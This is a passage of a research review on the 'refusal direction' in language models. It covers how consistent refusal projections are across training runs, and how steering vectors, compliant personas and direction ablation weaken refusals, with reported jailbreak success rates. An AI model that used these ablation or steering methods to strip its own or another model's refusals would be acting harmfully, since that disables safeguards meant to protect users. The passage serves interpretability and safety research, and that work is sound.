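A rare category of harm can have a lower projection onto the original refusal direction for two reasons. Its prompts may be as far from the harmless prompts as common harms are, but in a different direction, or they may produce a weaker response along the same direction. The original direction can't distinguish these cases, but recomputing it for the rare category can, because this removes the deficit only in the first case. The familiarity hypothesis predicts only the second case, although milder harm would produce it too.

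Researchers should score different prompts from the ones they use to recompute the direction, because a prompt that contributes to an average pulls the direction slightly towards itself. They should also check that the new direction doesn't just reflect the category's subject matter. This is a risk because *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports that a linear classifier can identify ten categories of harm from activations at the last prompt token, with AUCs of 0.89 to 0.97. The classifier already worked fairly well in the first layer, before the model has done much processing, which suggests that much of the information concerns vocabulary or topic. Adding harmless prompts on the same subjects to the contrast set would help to cancel out the effect of subject matter.

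Like *AdaSteer*, *ALTSTEER* (2026) uses a contrast set of only harmful prompts, comparing those the model refuses with those it answers. This choice could itself lower the scores of prompts from rare categories. At the rates Kumar and colleagues found after standard training, rare categories would make up 53% of the prompts that drew harmful answers and 35% of the others. The direction would then point partly away from whatever distinguishes rare categories. Using the same mix of categories in both groups would prevent this.

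### Leaving one category out

Researchers could test this directly by training copies of one model on equal amounts of safety data, leaving out a different category for each copy, such as fraud for one and malware for another. They would then compute a refusal direction for each copy from a contrast set that includes every category, and score the same new prompts on each copy's direction.

The familiarity hypothesis predicts that fraud prompts would score lower in the copy trained without fraud than in the copy trained without malware, and that malware prompts would show the reverse. Because every copy would get the same prompts, differences in severity or topic could not produce that pattern. Researchers would need to measure scores relative to each copy's averages for harmful and harmless prompts, since the scale of the activations could differ between copies. They would also need several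 copies for each missing category to check that the effect was larger than ordinary variation between training runs.

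## Do models trained on the same data give a prompt the same projection?

Models trained on the same data give a prompt similar refusal projections, but not identical ones. Among twelve 1-billion-parameter models, the average correlation between two models' projections on jailbreak prompts was about 0.96 when both were built on the same pretraining run, and about 0.56 when they were built on separate runs of the same data. A prompt's projection therefore depends partly on chance differences between training runs, not only on the data.

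Comparing two models trained on the same pretraining text and safety examples helps test the familiarity hypothesis, because both have had the same exposure to every prompt. If exposure alone determined a prompt's projection, both models would rank the prompts in the same order.

### Which jailbreaks work depends on the pretraining run

Chang and colleagues made this comparison in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, published in October 2026. They used DataDecide, a public collection with three pretraining runs on each of 25 data recipes. A recipe is a body of text with a particular choice of sources and filtering. The three runs differ only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. Chang and colleagues gave each of the 75 base models the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced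 150 models.

Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. For each prompt, the researchers calculated the share of each model's answers that were not refusals. They then correlated these shares between each pair of models, correcting for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt.

| What the two models share | Average correlation of non-refusal rates |
|---|---|
| Pretraining run, pretraining data and safety data | 0.984 |
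| Pretraining data and safety data | 0.811 |
| Safety data only | 0.779 |

A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and a new data recipe lowered it by another 0.032. This ranking held in all 25 recipes. The data recipe had more influence on how often a model failed to refuse, accounting for 49% of the variance in average non-refusal rates, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the order of the safety examples.

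Chang and colleagues also pretrained one of the models twice more from the same initial weights, with the data in the same order. Small differences in how the hardware carries out the arithmetic still made training diverge. The resulting models correlated at 0.844 with one another and with the original, not much above the 0.814 for separate seeds on that recipe.

The automatic judge often missed refusals. It put the average non-refusal rate at 53%, and an audit lowered that to about 28%. When two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand, agreement was still 0.156 higher between models from the same run than between models from separate runs.

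### Why raw directions can't be compared

The obvious way to compare two models would be to measure the angle between their refusal directions. This doesn't work because the axes of a model's activation space are arbitrary. Suppose we rotate every activation by a matrix $Q$ and adjust the weights so that each layer undoes the rotation when it reads from the residual stream. The model behaves exactly as before and every projection stays the same:

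$$(Q\hat{r}) \cdot (Qx) = \hat{r} \cdot x$$

Rotating a model's activation space changes its refusal direction but not a prompt's projection onto that direction. In two dimensions, for example, a quarter turn moves the direction (1, 0) to (0, 1) and the activation (3, 1) to (−1, 3), and the projection is 3 both before and after. Projecting the rotated activation onto the original direction would give −1, which is meaningless because the two belong to different coordinate systems.

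Starting training from different random weights has a similar effect, since nothing in training makes two runs use the same axes. Across the twelve models that Chang and colleagues built from one recipe, the average cosine similarity between refusal directions was 0.947 for models from the same pretraining run and −0.021 for models from different runs.

Removing another run's refusal direction from a model left the model's refusals almost unchanged. The researchers then used both models' activations on the same text to fit a rotation between the two spaces. After rotation, the other run's direction was on average 90% as effective at stopping refusals as the model's own. The fit depended heavily on the template tokens, which are identical for every prompt. When the researchers left those tokens out of the fit, the cosine between the rotated direction and the model's own fell from above 0.9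 to between 0.12 and 0.30 in the four models they checked.

Comparing projections requires no rotation. Each model scores the prompts on its own direction, and the two lists of scores can be correlated.

### How closely the projections agree

The projection is very repeatable within one model. Chang and colleagues split their contrast set in half, computed a direction from each half and correlated the resulting projections, which gave a reliability of 0.993 to 0.999. Joad and colleagues also found that repeated samples of prompts gave nearly the same direction. Random variation in which instructions were sampled for the contrast set therefore can't explain the disagreement between runs, though a contrast set from other sources might give a different ranking of prompts.

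No combination of layer and token passed the usual selection tests in all twelve models, so the researchers used the one that passed in the most models, which was layer 11 of 16 at the second-to-last template token. There, the correlations between projections from separate runs ranged from 0.42 to 0.67, compared with 0.93 to 0.98 within a run. Using cosines instead of projections narrowed the gap only slightly, from 0.40 to 0.36.

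Runs disagreed less on plain harmful requests, where the gap was 0.15. This figure is more relevant for scoring ordinary test prompts, and it suggests that runs differ mostly in how they respond to the text that jailbreaks add around a request.

### Whether the differences affect refusal

Runs could disagree about projections in ways that have nothing to do with behaviour. To check, Chang and colleagues took pairs of models $A$ and $B$ from separate runs of the same data. They asked whether the model with the higher projection on a prompt was also the one more likely to refuse it:

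$$\text{link} = -\operatorname{corr}\left(p_A(t) - p_B(t),\; v_A(t) - v_B(t)\right)$$

Here $p$ is the projection of prompt $t$, $v$ is the non-refusal rate, and the correlation is computed across prompts. A link of 1 would mean that differences in projection track differences in refusal perfectly.

| Where the projection is read | Gap between within-run and cross-run correlation | Link to refusal |
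|---|---|---|
| Layer 11, second-to-last token | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Layer 13, last token | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| Each model's own best layer and token | 0.10 | 0.10 |

These figures are for the main data recipe. The researchers had noticed the stronger correlation at layer 13 while exploring the twelve models, so they registered a prediction and tested it on 24 other recipes. In those recipes, the correlation was 0.575 at layer 13 and 0.306 at layer 11. A correlation of 0.575 accounts for about a third of the variance, so most of the difference in refusals remains unexplained.

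The layer 13 result doesn't simply reflect how likely the model already was to refuse at that layer. The researchers estimated this likelihood by converting the layer's activations directly into token probabilities. The estimate had a correlation of only 0.349, and controlling for it barely weakened the projection's correlation. The instruction's final token, which is a problem for the harmfulness direction, didn't explain the result either.

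An intervention gave stronger evidence. For each jailbreak prompt, the researchers changed one model's projection at layer 13 to match the score from a separate run, after putting both on the same scale. If $M$ is the original model, $M'$ the edited one, $O$ the model that supplied the scores and $M_{\text{copy}}$ a model from the same run as $M$, the effect is:

$$\text{closure} = \frac{r(M', O) - r(M, O)}{r(M, M_{\text{copy}}) - r(M, O)}$$

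Each $r$ is a correlation between non-refusal rates. In the first three pairs, the edit raised the correlation with $O$ from 0.80–0.84 to about 0.90, compared with a ceiling of about 0.98. The average closure over twelve pairs was 0.49, so one number per prompt accounted for about half of the difference between runs. Assigning the scores to the wrong prompts made the models differ more, and the same edit at layer 11 had almost no effect on average.

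The edit also applied to every token of the reply, so it shows the effect of changing the refusal signal throughout, not just the score at the end of the prompt.

### Could familiarity still determine the score?

A defender of the familiarity hypothesis can point out that 0.811 is a high correlation. All 150 models were trained on the same safety data, which could explain why even models with different pretraining data correlate at 0.779. Chang and colleagues had also removed the test prompts that exposure should affect most, those that overlapped with the post-training data. When they fine-tuned three of the base models on different safety data, the gap between same-run and separate-run pairs barely changed (0.178, compared with 0.175). But that gap doesn't show how closely models with different safety data agree.

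The correlation between runs, $\rho$, limits how strongly any measure of exposure that is the same for every run can correlate with the projection. If each projection is the sum of a part common to all runs and an independent part specific to one run, with the same variances in every run, then $\rho$ is the common part's share of the variance. The measure's correlation with the projection can then be at most $\sqrt{\rho}$. At layer 11, where $\rho$ is about 0.56, the limit is about 0.75.

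That is a loose upper bound on how much exposure contributes, because the common part also includes how harmful a request is, how openly it states the harm and how strong the jailbreak is. One test used prompts that combined 300 harmful requests with 91 jailbreak templates. Subtracting the average effect of each request and each template from the non-refusal rates widened the gap between within-run and cross-run correlations from 0.210 to 0.525. Much of the agreement between runs therefore came from some requests being easier for every model to refuse and some templates being stronger against every model.

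Familiarity might also differ between models trained on the same safety examples, because each pretraining run leads to its own way of representing text. One model may represent a role-play jailbreak much like the role-play examples in the safety data, while another represents it more like ordinary fiction. The prompt's projection onto the refusal direction would then differ between the two models.

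This version of the hypothesis could still be true given everything Chang and colleagues found, and their models would be good for testing it. Researchers could use each base model's activations, before safety training, to measure how far each prompt is from the safety examples. If prompts that were further away in one run than in another also had lower projections in that run, familiarity would explain some of the disagreement. A low score would still describe only the model that produced it, and a distance measured in a separate text-embedding model could not replace that score.

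### Personas and unrelated steering

The score can change even when the prompt and the training stay the same. Developers sometimes steer a model towards a trait or an output format by adding a vector $v$ to its activations, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$. The refusal projection at that layer then becomes:

$$\hat{r} \cdot (x + \alpha v) = \hat{r} \cdot x + \alpha\,(\hat{r} \cdot v)$$

*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for any linear safety score. Adding a fixed vector $v$ shifts every prompt's score by the same amount, so the prompts' ranking at that layer doesn't change. But if $v$ points partly away from refusal, every harmful prompt will look less familiar when compared with averages from the unsteered model.

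Some steering methods can change the ranking too. Xiong and colleagues made models produce JSON, a structured data format, by adding more of a steering vector to activations that had less of it, so the shift varied between prompts. Llama-2 7B went from answering none of a set of harmful requests to answering 11.5% of them, although the vector came entirely from harmless examples. In a two-dimensional t-SNE plot of layer 30 activations, 58% of the steered harmful prompts fell on the harmless side of a boundary, but that percentage is only a rough guide because t-SNE distorts distances.

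Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters towards traits such as sycophancy and self-awareness, and measured the cosine between each steering vector and the model's refusal direction. In five of the models, this cosine explained 85% to 91% of the variation in how much a vector changed the success of one type of jailbreak, but in the smallest model it explained 2%.

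However, when they removed the refusal component from the vectors, the changes in jailbreak success shrank by only 15% to 25% in those five models. The overlap therefore predicts the damage much better than it explains it. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, found the same in Llama-3.1-8B. Steering raised the average jailbreak success rate from 1.5% to 12.5%, and removing the refusal direction from the vectors lowered it only to 10.8%. Removing a direction they had optimized for this purpose lowered it to 2.3%. Steering unrelated to refusal can evidently weaken it mostly through changes that the refusal projection doesn't capture.

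Personas are an even clearer example. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) added a vector for a compliant persona at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B. Refusals on 313 harmful prompts fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, although over half the replies were incoherent or incomplete rather than clearly compliant. The persona vector had a cosine of −0.18 with the refusal direction at that layer, so adding it would lower the projection there. It can't have changed the projection at earlier layers, where researchers usually measure it, so a prompt could keep its normal projection at layer 12 and almost never be refused.

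Zhong and Li conclude that the persona stops the model from expressing a refusal it has already computed. Adding the refusal direction back at layer 14 didn't help, but adding it at layers 22 and 24 restored refusals to 65.5%. Removing the persona direction at layer 20 brought refusals back to 96.8%, but they had just added it at that layer, so the removal mostly undid the steering. Removing it two layers later brought refusals back to 85.9%, which is better evidence for their conclusion.

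### The choice of layer and token

The table of links to refusal also shows that the standard way of choosing a direction can pick one that controls refusal well but is a poor scale for comparing prompts across models. When Chang and colleagues removed the direction at each model's own best layer and token, each of the twelve models more than doubled its rate of answering plain harmful requests. But differences in projection at those locations were almost unrelated to differences in refusal between runs.

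Part of the reason is that the best token ranged from the first template token to the last. It varied even between models from the same pretraining run, so the small gap of 0.10 in that row of the table doesn't mean separate runs agreed closely. Across all layers and template tokens, the gap ranged from 0.02 to 0.86, and it was largest where the link to refusal was close to zero.

The selected token position also varies among larger models. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, the selected layer for Llama-3.1-8B is 11 at every stage of training, but the selected token is fourth from the end in the base model, second from the end after fine-tuning, and last in the finished chat model. Epifantsev and colleagues measure their cosines at the last token in Qwen3-8B and at the fifth from the end in Llama-3.1-8B. *COSMIC*, a 2025 method for identifying refusal directions, searches five token positions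 at every layer and selects one.

Other selection rules can also find a direction whose removal reduces refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* chose the layer with the widest gap in projection, and removing the direction found there cut refusals of harmful prompts from 68% to 20%. A drop in refusals therefore doesn't identify a single correct place to measure the score.

### Larger, reasoning and non-transformer models

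The comparison between pretraining runs stops at 1 billion parameters. Chang and colleagues found similar gaps in refusal behaviour at 150 and 300 million parameters, but the link between projections and refusal was weaker in these smaller models. In the 300-million-parameter models, it was 0.49 at the last token of layer 13. The 150-million-parameter models have only 12 layers, and the link was 0.34 at the last layer. The link may keep growing in larger models, or the runs may start to agree more. Testing this would take a lot of compute, since a single 7-billion-parameter run in an earlier study of random seeds took about 15,000 hours on A100 chips.

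Comparisons between larger models have mostly tested whether a refusal direction from one model still works when rotated to fit another. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) transferred a direction from Llama-3.1-8B to Falcon-Mamba-7B, which passes information between tokens through a running state instead of attention. Removing the transferred direction raised the success rate of harmful requests from 10.5% to 44%, about the same as removing Falcon-Mamba's own direction. Removing a random direction had no such effect. The result was less clear in RWKV-6, another model without attention, where the transferred direction raised the rate from 3% to 55% but a random one also raised it to 32%.

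Bosco and Srinivasan also trained a harm classifier for each model and tested it on kinds of harm left out of its training. Across eight such categories, the accuracy of a classifier carried over from Llama correlated at 0.99 with that of Falcon-Mamba's own. The two classifiers therefore did worse on the same categories, but this doesn't show that the models gave individual prompts the same scores, which the familiarity hypothesis requires.

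Their work adds a choice beyond layer and token, which is whether to compute the direction from the residual stream or from the update that a layer adds to it. They got usable steering directions from the update. At the strengths they used, directions from the residual stream often produced broken text. Arditi and colleagues steered successfully with such directions, so the difference may depend on the model and the steering strength.

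The projection at the end of the prompt is less informative for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, sampled five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts in four models, then five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain agreed much more than answers to the same prompt. In one example, a distilled Llama model complied when its reasoning opened by trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft, but refused when it opened by noting that someone was asking how to do so. The prompt's projection was the same in both cases, because the model computes it before the reasoning starts.

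In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated the two influences in the same distilled Llama model. Steering against refusal reversed 39% of refusals when they kept the original reasoning, 70% when they deleted it, and 94% when the model wrote new reasoning under steering. The new reasoning alone kept 48% of that effect after steering stopped.

The projection also depends on the token position at which it is measured. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracked refusal with a trained classifier instead of a difference in means. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the refusal score stayed high during the reasoning and dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Measured slightly earlier, the same prompt would have looked like one the model was about to refuse. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports that the refusal signal in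 GPT-OSS-20B is spread over four token positions, so a projection at any one of them could miss part of it. For Qwen3-14B, *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) selected layer 25 of 40 and the fourth token from the end.

Diffusion language models fill in a whole reply over many steps rather than left to right, so the reply has no single starting point. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) tracked refusal in two such models by summing the probability of typical refusal words at each step. In LLaDA-8B, 98% of the replies that ended up unsafe had shown a refusal signal during generation, but the signal lasted about 7 steps on average, compared with 21 for safe replies.
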